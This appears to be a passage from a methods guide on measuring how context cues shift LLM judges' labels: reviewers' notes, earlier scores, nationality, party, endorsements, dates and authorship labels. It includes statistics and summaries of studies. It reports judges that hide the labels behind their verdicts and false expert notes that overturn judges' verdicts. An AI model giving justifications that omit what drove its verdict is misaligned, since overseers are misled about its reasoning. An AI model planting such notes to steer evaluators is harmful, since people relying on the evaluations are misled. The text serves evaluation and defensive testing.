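Suppose the reversed note, which is unfavourable, changes 9 labels from "harmful" to "not harmful" and 21 the other way, a net increase of 3 points in the share of harmful labels. Relative to the placebo, the favourable note then lowers that share by 5.5 points and the unfavourable note raises it by 4.5, so the labels follow the reviewer's verdict. If both notes had lowered the share by about 7 points, the mere mention of an examination would be the more likely cause.

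### Whether the changes make labels more accurate

With trusted labels, the tester can sort the flips into harmful and helpful ones. (A harmful flip makes a correct label wrong, whichever label that is, so the term has nothing to do with the label "harmful".)

harmful flip rate = (correct blind labels that the cue makes wrong) / (all correct blind labels)

helpful flip rate = (wrong blind labels that the cue makes correct) / (all wrong blind labels)

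Suppose 100 of the 400 posts have trusted labels, and the judge labelled 80 of those 100 correctly in the blind arm. The note makes 8 of these 80 labels wrong and corrects 3 of the other 20. The harmful flip rate is 8/80, or 10%, and the helpful flip rate is 3/20, or 15%. Accuracy still falls from 80% to 75%, because four times as many labels were correct as wrong before the note was added.

Both rates depend on how often the cue is right. Hu and Qu, who use the same two denominators, found that asserting the correct answer without attributing it to anyone fixed 63.1% of the initially wrong answers, while asserting a wrong answer made a similar share, 66.5%, of the initially correct answers wrong. A test with only accurate notes will therefore produce mostly helpful flips, and one with only false notes will produce mostly harmful ones. The notes in the test should be right about as often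 as they are in practice. If they aren't, the tester should report the results for accurate and false notes separately.

A subset of 100 posts contains only about 11 flips, too few for a precise rate. A more efficient approach is to get trusted labels for all 44 posts whose labels changed and for a random sample of the rest. Annotators should see the two groups mixed, without the judge's labels. The changed posts then give an exact count of harmful and helpful flips, and the sample is used only to estimate how many unchanged labels were correct.

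### Noise at temperature 0

A repeated blind run is still needed at temperature 0, because the token probabilities themselves vary between identical requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives two reasons for this variation. A provider processes many users' requests together, and the other requests in a batch affect the result. Successive requests may also go to different processors.

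In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini's average flip rate fell from 13.3% at temperature 1 to 2.8% at temperature 0, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 13.9% to 7.9%. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still gave differing verdicts on seven of the 29 questions, and on one of them the verdicts split evenly. The study compared closely matched answers, which makes changes more likely. Its main run also shuffled the order of the two answers, so order rather than noise may have caused some of the changes at temperature 1.

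These figures also use a different definition of the flip rate, the share of runs that disagree with the majority verdict. The noise floor is the rate at which two runs disagree with each other, which is higher. If 14% of the runs on an item disagree with the majority, two random runs will disagree with probability 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24%. A noise floor from one study can't be compared with a flip rate from another without checking the definitions.

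Longer outputs vary more visibly. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature 0 produced distinct texts in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o-mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B. A different text doesn't always contain a different label, but a judge that writes out its reasoning first has more chances to reach a different label. Some models, such as GPT-5, don't let users choose a temperature. The noise floor should therefore come from two runs with the same model and settings that will produce the real labels.

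### Repeated runs are not new items

Running every item five times in each arm gives 2,000 labels per arm, but the test still covers only 400 items. Suppose the placebo changes the same 20 labels in all five runs, 13 in one direction and 7 in the other. Treating each run as a separate item raises those counts to 65 and 35, and the statistic rises from 1.8 to 30²/100, or 9.0, so an effect that chance could easily explain now looks significant.

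How much a repeat adds depends on how closely the runs agree. If ρ is the correlation between runs on the same item, then K runs carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, estimated such correlations for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax's M2 series, each used as a judge. They sampled each judge's verdict several times at temperature 0.7 and took a majority vote. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges, the correlation between errors was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models. With a correlation of 0.95, five votes are equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes. Accordingly, the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

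*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* reports an experiment in which a model read two business descriptions and judged which business was more likely to succeed, from the viewpoint of an investor, a founder or an environmental activist. The model answered each version 20 times. The probability of choosing the first business differed by up to 85 percentage points between viewpoints. These repeats leave no doubt that there is a difference for this pair, but it could be much smaller for other pairs, and more runs on the same pair would not show this.

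Repeated runs are still useful if the tester averages them before the analysis. For each post, the tester calculates the share of runs with the label "harmful" in each arm, then compares the 400 pairs of shares. Averaging reduces what Wang calls prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Data noise comes from having one set of questions rather than another, and only more questions reduce it. If the study will never use any posts beyond these 400, only prediction noise matters. To draw conclusions about other posts, the tester has to allow for both kinds of noise.

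### Resampling by item or task

Resampling, also called the bootstrap, can estimate the uncertainty in any of these measures. A program draws 400 posts at random from the original 400, putting each one back after drawing it, so some posts appear several times and others not at all. Each drawn post keeps its labels from every arm and run. The program calculates the net shift for this new set, then repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is a 95% confidence interval. The same draws can give intervals for the flip rate, the difference between the cue and the placebo, or a harmful flip rate.

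Items often come in groups, such as ten records of agents attempting the same task, or all the replies in one conversation. If a cue changes one label in a group, it is more likely to change the others. McNemar's test assumes that items are independent, so it overstates the evidence. The program should draw whole tasks or conversations rather than single items, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends for grouped data. Under the formula for repeated runs, 400 records from 40 tasks of ten records each, with a correlation of 0.3 within tasks, carry about as much information as 108 independent records.

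Hu and Qu faced the same problem when they pooled results across models and test sets. Each of their percentages is based on 6,860 trials, but the trials are not independent because different models answered the same questions. They therefore treat the simple intervals around the percentages as descriptive and test for an effect of the expert panel with a statistical model that accounts for this grouping.

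### How many items a test needs

The number of items depends on the net shift that the tester wants to detect and on the flip rate. More flips in both directions make the same shift harder to see. For an 80% chance of detecting a real shift with McNemar's test at the usual 5% threshold, an approximate formula is:

items needed = 8 × flip rate / (net shift)²

Both rates go into the formula as fractions, so 7 points is 0.07.

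| Net shift to detect | Flip rate 5% | Flip rate 10% | Flip rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,000 items | 2,000 items | 4,000 items |
| 5 points | 160 items | 320 items | 640 items |
| 10 points | Impossible | 80 items | 160 items |

With a flip rate of 11% and a net shift of 7 points, about 180 posts would be enough to detect the effect of the reviewer's note. Detecting a difference of 5.5 points between the note and the placebo takes about 420 posts if the two arms disagree on 16% of them, so a test with 400 is borderline.

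Wang does a similar calculation for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When two models each solve about half the problems and the analysis ignores that they attempted the same ones, their observed scores must differ by at least 11 points to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. A true difference equal to the threshold would reach significance only about half the time, so detecting it reliably requires a larger set of problems.

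### Choosing the wording in advance

A tester can write the reviewer's note in many ways, and each wording tested is another chance of a false positive. If ten wordings all have no effect, the probability that at least one passes the 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. It would be just as misleading for a company to try ten wordings, pick the one that changes the fewest labels and report that its judge ignores reviewers' notes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* warns that cheap model calls make it easy to keep adjusting a prompt until it produces the desired result.

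The simplest protection is to write down the cue, the placebo and the main measure before running the test. If the wording needs work, the tester can try versions on one set of items and test the chosen version on another. A tester who runs several wordings should report them all and correct for the number of tests. Holm's correction sorts the tests by p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. With 18 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/18 (about 0.0028), the next smallest below 0.05/17, and so on until one fails.

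Yang and colleagues applied this correction to 18 exact McNemar tests, which compared each judge with the next larger or newer one on three sets of paired answers. Only two differences remained significant, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. On LLMBar, the larger of the two was right on 61.7% of the pairs and the smaller on 46.3%. None of the nine tests between successive MiniMax releases was significant even before the correction, though this doesn't prove that those judges are equivalent.

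### Agreement corrected for chance

Many studies report how far two sets of labels agree, rather than how many labels changed. Raw agreement is simply 100% minus the flip rate, and it can look high when one label is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the two blind runs agree on 97% of the posts. If each run labels 40% of the posts harmful, they would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 52%, by chance. Kappa is then (0.97 − 0.52)/0.48, or 0.94. The same calculation gives 0.76 between the blind and cue arms.

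Suppose that each blind run labels only 8 of the 400 posts harmful, and that 12 labels still differ between the runs. Agreement is again 97%, but kappa falls to 0.23, and only 2 of the 8 posts labelled harmful in the first run keep that label in the second. A noise floor of 3%, though small for a common label, can therefore make the measurement of a rare label unreliable.

Kappa should be calculated over many different items. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, six models each compared the same pair of business descriptions 20 times. The average kappa between models was 0.026, although they gave the same answer 58.7% of the time. Because every run judged the same pair, one model's first run has no particular connection to another's first run, and kappa would be close to zero even if the models had identical preferences. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that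 kappa is strictly meant for distinct items. The low kappa is therefore poor evidence that the models disagree. How often each model chose the first description is better evidence, since one chose it every time and another only 15% of the time.

### Repeating the test with other prompts and judges

A cue that has no effect with one prompt and model may change the labels with another. To check this on a task with a single label, the protocol in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* calls for at least three paraphrases of the question and ten runs of each, or 30 calls per item. It recommends three to five paraphrases, 20 runs of each and two unrelated models, or 120 to 200 calls per item. The five arms of the context test multiply these numbers by five. With 400 items, even the minimum comes to 60,000 calls, so a tester may prefer to use several prompts and models on a smaller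 set that includes the borderline items.

Under the protocol, researchers first run the prompts at a temperature of about 1 to see how much the labels vary. They decide in advance how to combine the labels, normally by majority vote across runs, then prompts, then models. They then collect a final label at temperature 0. In a context test, the runs at temperature 1 can't be used as the noise floor for the final labels, because they usually vary more than labels produced at temperature 0.

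Under the protocol, researchers should also replace the majority vote if kappa between models is below 0.6, using a method that weights each model by its estimated reliability. If kappa between prompts or models is below 0.4, people should review the items or the researchers should redesign the task. Researchers should rerun a fixed audit set of items with known labels whenever the model's version or settings change. Some items should contain a superficial cue that points to the wrong label, to test whether the model follows the cue. If the labels will be used in a statistical analysis, experts should also annotate 5% to 10% of the texts. The paper is a preliminary draft that presents its suggested numbers of prompts, runs and models as defaults and leaves the best balance among them to future simulations.

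Changing the judge calls for a new test because judges differ in how sensitive they are to answer order. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers in their audit, the smallest Qwen3 judge changed 32.0% of its verdicts on LLMBar, while the MiniMax judges changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. More accurate judges changed fewer verdicts, but every judge changed some. The audit doesn't report how often verdicts change between two identical runs, so some of these changes may be noise.

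Yang and colleagues also recommend recording how many replies the software could read in each condition and how it treated the rest. In their own experiment with debates between judges, the program recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not save the raw replies. Some pairs of judges appeared to gain around 30 points in accuracy through debate, but without the raw replies, nobody can tell how much of that gain came from discussion and how much from unreadable verdicts. A context test can go wrong in the same way. If a reviewer's note prompts the judge to add an explanation that the program cannot read, and the program records every unreadable reply as "not harmful", the judge will appear more lenient even if its verdicts have not changed.

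## Checking for effects of author, source and endorsement

Datasets often store facts about an item alongside it, such as its author, the author's nationality or party, its date, or the people who support it. Any of these fields can change the label if it is included in the prompt, because a model has learned from its training data what a Green politician or a person from China is likely to say. This can happen even though the fields, unlike an expert's judgment of the item, don't state what the label should be.

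### Nationality and model names

Germani and Spitale (2025) tested both kinds of attribution in the preprint *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. *Science Advances* published the study in November 2025 as *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, and the preprint gives the detailed figures. They used OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large, in versions from late 2024 and January 2025. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, from vaccination mandates to Taiwan's sovereignty, for a total of 4,800.

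Every model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. In the blind condition, the prompt gave no source. In the other nine, it attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name.

In the blind condition, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. Agreement here means agreement with the statement, whereas kappa measures whether two models give the same item the same label. The high figures are less surprising given that the researchers had asked the models for the right position on each topic, and most of the answers were ones other models could endorse. Taiwan was an exception, with DeepSeek's blind ratings averaging 91.7% for its own statements and 56.3% for Grok 2's.

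Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered the average rating from all four models. DeepSeek's fell the most, by 6.2 points across all topics. On three topics in international politics (Taiwan, the war in Ukraine and the war in Gaza), DeepSeek's average fell by 24.4 points, Grok 2's by 14.2, Mistral's by 4.5 (not statistically significant) and o3-mini's by 2.6. One sentence in the preprint can be read to mean that DeepSeek's rating fell *to* almost 25%, but the paper defines the figure as a difference from the blind average. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a press summary, mentions a reduction of "up to 75 percent", about three times DeepSeek's average fall on those topics.

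The effect of the author's nationality depended on the topic. On Gaza, DeepSeek's ratings rose by 1.2 points for Chinese authors and fell by 1.5 for American ones. On environmental topics, Chinese authorship had no visible effect. On healthcare, American authorship lowered ratings, especially Grok 2's.

The models' explanations suggest that they judged whether a statement was typical of its author. DeepSeek scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", with the explanation that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 scored a statement supporting universal public healthcare at 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA", with the explanation that the text did not fit the American system. Such explanations can leave out the real cause of a score, but this one fits the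 pattern across topics. Germani and Spitale argue that the models learned to associate people with their governments' positions, and that training models to be cautious about politics could have had the same effect.

An author's nationality could be legitimate evidence for some labels, such as whether a text departs from the official line in the author's country, but it is irrelevant to whether the text is right. The neutral "a person" condition changed average ratings only slightly, by 0.67 points for o3-mini, so merely mentioning an author can't explain the fall for China. Each model rated each statement once per condition, so the study didn't measure how much ratings vary when a prompt is repeated. Random variation is unlikely to explain a fall of 24 points averaged over 600 statements, but the drops to 0% each compare two single replies and may not be typical.

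Attribution to an unspecified language model had much smaller effects. It lowered Mistral's ratings by 0.85 points, DeepSeek's by 0.53 and Grok 2's by 0.34, and raised o3-mini's by 0.60. These differences are all below one point, and the label "a person" also lowered ratings from the same three models, so they are weak evidence for the "built-in distrust of machine-generated content" that Spitale describes in the press summary. Every model except o3-mini gave lower ratings when told that it had written the text itself. The labels with model names also gave a country, as in "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China", so the effect of a model's reputation can't be separated from that of its nationality.

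### Party labels

Political scientists had already found that party names influence human coders. In an experiment published in 2018, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had ten people classify 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative, or neutral or unclear. They removed the real party names and randomly added one of four party names, or none, to each statement. A typical item read "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", with or without a party name after "We".

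Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model labelled every statement in all five versions, ten times at temperature 0, and the researchers took the majority label. They estimated these changes relative to the version without a party:

| Party named | Positive labels | Negative labels |
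|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 points | −10.9 points |
| Social Democrats (center-left) | +6.7 points | −5.6 points |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 points | +17.2 points |

The People's Party, on the center-right, had a smaller negative effect that was significant only when the analysis accounted for differences between statements.

The human coders reacted to the Greens and the Freedom Party but showed no significant reaction to the two centrist parties. The evidence for this contrast is stronger for the Social Democrats than for the People's Party, because the human estimate for the People's Party is too imprecise to rule out the effect found in the models.

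Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party labels influence models more than people. In their comparison, the Green label raised the probability of a positive label by 45.6 points for models and by 22 for people. The 45.6 points apply to a statement of average content, which the models would otherwise label neutral about 77% of the time. The 13.9 points in the table are the increase in the overall share of positive labels, from about 42% to 56%, implied by the coefficients in the paper. The overall increase is smaller because many statements are so clearly positive or negative that no party name would change their labels.

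Even the like-for-like comparison is uncertain, because this kind of regression measures an effect relative to the variation it can't explain. If the ten people disagreed with one another more than the four models did, an equally strong influence would look weaker in the people.

"Modern and objective" could describe either a more open policy or a stricter one, so the party name could be legitimate evidence of which is meant, unless a researcher will use the labels to compare parties. The test had a condition without a party name but no placebo condition with an invented party. Party names shifted labels in both directions, so the extra words alone can't explain the results.

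Repeated runs agreed closely. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance, averaged 0.78 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and nearly 1 for the Llama models. Agreement with the human coders was lower and depended on which party a statement was attributed to. For GPT-4o, it was 0.68 for the Social Democrats and 0.37 for the Freedom Party. Someone who validated the model only on the first set of statements would have overestimated its agreement with the coders on the second.

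The later journal version, *LLMs as annotators*, keeps the main conclusion that models use party cues when they evaluate political statements. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), which examines how human experts and models label the ideology of American news articles, also supports this conclusion. For both, favorable sentiment towards Democratic figures moved labels to the left, and favorable sentiment towards Republican figures moved them to the right. This supports the idea that models and people share expectations about parties. But the political names were part of the articles, so the study doesn't measure the effect of adding a party name to an unchanged text.

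### A famous backer

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* tested the effect of endorsements on its question about which of two businesses was more likely to succeed. The researchers added a sentence saying that Peter Thiel, a well-known technology investor, "backs this model" (the business model). Other versions instead named Elon Musk or, as an unknown backer, Saeid Kazemi, one of the paper's authors. Compared with Kazemi's name, Thiel's moved the answers by 12.7 percentage points and Musk's by 13.2.

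The unknown name is a good placebo because the rest of the sentence is identical. But the experiment had no condition without an endorsement, so it can't show whether the famous names helped a business or the unknown name hurt it. The endorsement as quoted also doesn't specify which of the two businesses has the backing. The model answered 20 times per name at temperature 1. Every answer was about the same pair of descriptions used in the paper's other tests, so the typical size of the effect is unknown. The paper's description of this experiment doesn't name the model.

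The paper calls the effect contamination, but the question was about success, and a famous investor can bring money, customers and publicity. The endorsement is therefore evidence for a forecast, though it should be irrelevant to a rating of the idea or the writing. A model may not distinguish these questions. In another test with the same two descriptions and no endorsement, answers about which business was more likely to succeed were statistically indistinguishable from answers about which was the better idea. A tester could therefore add the endorsement to a question about writing quality. If the famous name changes those answers too, its relevance to business success can't justify the effect.

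### Dates, education and unexplained verdicts

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended *The Silent Judge*, the experiment in which GPT-4o preferred answers dated 2025 to answers dated 1950. It tested six judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B. Each judge chose the better text in 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers gave the two texts in a pair different labels, then swapped the labels. The labels described the text's date, its source (such as a human author or a language model), or the author's education, age, gender or ethnicity.

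The paper defines its verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change after the swap, which is a flip rate. But its tables report a net shift, which is the difference between the two arrangements in how often the judge chose the first text.

For stories, the net shifts were:

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
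| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

These numbers compare a favorable arrangement of labels with an unfavorable one. The distance from a blind verdict could be about half as large.

Judges also favored texts by older authors. Gender had little net effect, between −6 and 4 points across both sets of texts, and most effects of ethnicity were similarly small. The data are too limited to support the researchers' conclusion that the judges are effectively insensitive to gender labels. With 100 pairs and a flip rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 6 points either way.

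The cue acknowledgment rate measures how often a judge mentions the label in its written justification. For stories, Qwen3 mentioned education in 13% of its justifications, although education shifted its verdicts by a net 74 points. No judge mentioned the author's age in any justification for a story, although age shifted Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts by 29 points. Judges mentioned some labels more often in their justifications for factual answers. Qwen3 mentioned education in 76% of these and Gemma in 58%, while the other four judges did so in 7% or fewer.

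A judge may mention a label and then disregard it, so a mention doesn't prove influence. Qwen3 mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its justifications for factual answers, where the net shift was only 3 points. Leaving a label out doesn't mean that the judge is hiding something either, since the judge only had to give a brief reason why the chosen text was better. Because justifications can mention labels that had no effect and omit labels that did, someone checking for cue effects still has to compare the verdicts.

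Some of these labels, such as "expert" or a recent date, could be legitimate evidence about a factual answer. GPT-4o's verdicts on factual answers moved by 18 points when the labels were "expert" and "unknown source", compared with 7 points when they were "human" and "unknown source". Using an author's education to judge a story is much harder to defend, because the judge can read the story itself. The "unknown source" label is the closest to a neutral condition, and the other kinds of label have none. The study used temperature 0 but did not report how often verdicts changed between identical runs, so some of the smaller shifts may be noise.

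### Authorship labels on judges from 2026

The judges in these studies with names and dates are all old by now. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested whether ten newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, favor work that they are told is their own. Earlier experiments had trouble separating the effect of the label from the effect of the text, because a judge might recognize its own style. Brand names can also complicate the results. Chae and colleagues describe an experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the name Claude raised the scores of blog posts and the name Gemini lowered them, which could reflect the models' reputations.

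Each of the ten models repeatedly picked the 20 most useful story elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, so the items contained no writing by the models. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, dimensionality, coherence and tellability (whether the story would be worth telling). In the first experiment, they scored them without being told which model had made each selection. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections, but good selections also tended to score well with other judges. Two judges gave nearly all selections similar scores. After the researchers excluded these two and adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the average advantage for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points.

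The second experiment paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally in the blind condition, one by the judge itself and one by another model. It labelled each either "your own selection" or "another language model", regardless of who had made it:

| Actual source | Average score when labelled as the judge's own | Average score when labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
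| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed scores by about 0.4 points, while the actual source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with blind scoring, the "own" label raised the average score and the other label lowered it.

The judge can see the whole selection, so the label is not legitimate evidence here. There was no neutral label, such as "a selection", but extra text alone can't explain movement in opposite directions. The same label may have less effect on factual answers, because this task is unusual and its criteria leave much room for judgment.

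These results differ in part from those for older models. In the experiment by Germani and Spitale, three of four models gave *lower* ratings when told that they had written the text. The tasks and the wording of the labels also differed, so the reversal doesn't prove that newer models have changed, but a tester can't assume the direction of the effect. Chae and colleagues tested only authorship by language models, so their study doesn't show how strongly the same judges react to nationality, party, endorsements or dates.

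### Metadata fields to test

A press release from the Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, recommends running the same questions with and without the source. This check is more informative with a repeated blind run and a neutral version of the label.

These are the main fields to look for in a complete prompt, including its tags and file names:

| Field | Versions to compare | When it may be legitimate evidence |
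|---|---|---|
| Nationality or location | The actual country, another country, "a person" | The label concerns the author's relation to that country |
| Party, employer or publisher | The actual organisation, an opposing one, an invented one | The label compares the text with the organisation's position |
| Name, title or education | The actual details, an unfamiliar name without a title, no author | The item makes a factual claim that the judge can't check |
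| Investor or endorser | A famous name, an unknown name, no endorsement | The label is a forecast of success |
| Date | The actual date, a much older or newer one, no date | The facts may have changed |
| Model name or "your own answer" | The judge's own name, another model's name, "a language model" | The label concerns the system that produced the text |
| Age, gender or ethnicity | Each value in turn, no value | The meaning depends on who is speaking, as with a reclaimed slur |

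## Checking for effects of earlier scores, reviewers' notes and other agents' views

Some context includes an explicit label, such as an earlier draft's score, a reviewer's note that the work failed, or other AI agents' answers, while an author's name or a date only suggests one.

### Scores from an earlier round

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested 20 texts, five each from summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. These included the piece of creative writing whose score fell from 5.00 to 4.36. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write texts that were competent but not exceptional, and replaced any that were uniformly excellent or poor.

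Eight judges scored every text from 0 to 5 with three versions of the prompt. The first had no added context, the second had a notice that the text was a revision, and the third had the notice, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and an earlier score drawn at random from 0 to 3.99. Each judge scored each version 100 times at each of four temperatures. The 192,000 calls produced 185,271 valid scores. A score of 4 or more counted as acceptance.

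The full block changed the results as follows, compared with no added context:

| Judge | Average score | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
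| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

The fall in the average score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, although for Llama 3.3 70B it was too small to matter. The changes in acceptance for these two judges could be due to chance. The researchers calculated the uncertainty by resampling texts rather than calls.

A small change in scores can change the acceptance rate a lot if many scores are near the cutoff. Gemma's average score fell by only 0.07, but its acceptance rate fell more than that of Llama 3.2 3B, whose average fell by 0.25. In a system that revises an answer until the judge accepts it, one rejection could make the next more likely, because each rejection adds another low score to the next prompt.

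Scores fell much less for code review (0.05 on average) than for the other three kinds of task (0.28 to 0.34). Temperature made no clear difference. Scores fell in 50 of the 60 combinations of judge and text with an average blind score from 3.0 up to 4.5, so the drop isn't fully explained by texts with nearly perfect blind scores having more room to fall than to rise.

We can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect came from the earlier score, because the block also contained an attempt number. On the creative-writing text, the revision notice alone lowered GPT-4.1's average to 4.80, and the rest of the block lowered it by a further 0.44. In a follow-up on one summary, the attempt number stayed at 2 while the earlier score varied, and GPT-4.1's new score rose by about 0.27 for each additional point in the earlier one. On the creative-writing text, by contrast, the size of the earlier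 score made almost no difference.

All the earlier scores were below 4 because the researchers assumed that accepted answers wouldn't be scored again. The main experiment therefore can't distinguish a judge that moves towards any earlier score from one that becomes stricter whenever it sees a rejected draft. A test with high earlier scores, such as 4.9, could tell them apart.

### Earlier labels on real messages

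Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, based on Llama 3 8B, had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly.

GPT-4.1 reclassified the 222 errors. It corrected 48 of them (21.6%) without added context and 51 with a revision notice, but only 25 (11.3%) when the prompt also showed the old, wrong label. It repeated the old mistake on 65.8% of these messages without seeing the old label, and on 81.5% when it saw it. Someone who knew only the 81.5% figure would greatly overestimate the label's influence, because the two models make many of the same mistakes independently.

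For the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers made up a wrong earlier label. When the prompt included this label, GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It had labelled 167 of them correctly without an earlier label in the prompt, and it changed 17 of those labels (10.2%) to the made-up one. The full harmful flip rate may be slightly higher, since a correct label could also change to the other wrong option.

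Every earlier label in the test was wrong, so the test could hardly produce any helpful flips. In practice, the old classifier's label would be right about half the time, which is also how often GPT-4.1 was right in the blind condition across all 441 messages. Seeing the old labels might therefore correct some errors as well as cause others. The experiment shows that GPT-4.1 is not an independent check on labels it can see, but it doesn't show whether seeing them would lower its overall accuracy in practice.

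### A false note to a judge that can check the work

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges resist false claims when they can check the facts themselves. Its four judges could use tools to inspect the results of an AI agent's work. The five datasets covered databases, file organization, web research, work in a computer terminal and software bug fixes. Automatic checks independent of the judges determined whether each agent had succeeded.

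Each judge evaluated each item three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a note to the system prompt claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the agent's work and was confident that it had failed or succeeded. The note always contradicted the judge's majority verdict. The judge evaluated the item three more times with the note, and the researchers took the new majority.

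| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts made wrong | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |

The paper reports that the note overturns up to 40% of correct verdicts, which matches the average for Opus when all five datasets count equally. Rates for individual datasets ranged from 3% for Sonnet on bug fixes (10 of 393) to 77% for Qwen on databases (36 of 47). Sonnet had also attempted the bug-fix tasks as the agent, so its low rate there may partly reflect a preference for its own work. Opus was the most accurate judge without the note but also the most easily swayed by it.

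Taking the majority of three runs reduces random variation but doesn't rule it out as the cause of a changed verdict, although Brown and colleagues say it does. If a judge gives the correct verdict on an item in 80% of runs, a second set of three runs without the note would still produce a wrong majority about 10% of the time. Because the note always contradicts the first verdict, any random change counts as an effect of the note. Taking a second majority without the note would have measured how often verdicts change at random.

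Comparing the expert's note with a weaker one shows that noise can't explain most of the effect. In the weaker note, someone who had "only skimmed this quickly" thought that the agent might not have finished the task. This note overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts across judges and datasets, compared with 31% for the expert's note. Both figures include noise, so the 20-point difference is better evidence of the expert note's influence than the 31% alone.

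### What makes a note persuasive

To find out which features of the note mattered, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet a different task. It read records of failed attempts and marked which of seven or nine kinds of error each one contained. The note named all of these kinds. The researchers took the kinds that Sonnet left unmarked when it had no note and measured what percentage of them it marked when it had one.

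| Feature of the note | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | States that the errors are present: 65% | Says that they should be verified: 22% |
| Authority | Domain expert: 80% | Earlier language-model judge: 38% |
| Decisiveness | "Definitely": 62% | "Possibly": 22% |
| Placement | System prompt: 77% | Five messages spread through the agent's record: 34% |

Most of the effect came from the assertion itself. A claim with no named source had an effect of 62%, and naming an expert added 18 points. In Hu and Qu's experiment with panels of experts, the assertion alone also caused most of the wrong answers. Attributing the claim to an automated checker, rather than giving no source, reduced the effect from 62% to 54%.

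A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo of the same length, so mentioning a review is not enough to explain the results. However, this comparison comes from the error-marking task, and the main pass-or-fail experiment had no placebo arm. The error-marking task also had no answer key, so some of the extra errors Sonnet marked may have been real.

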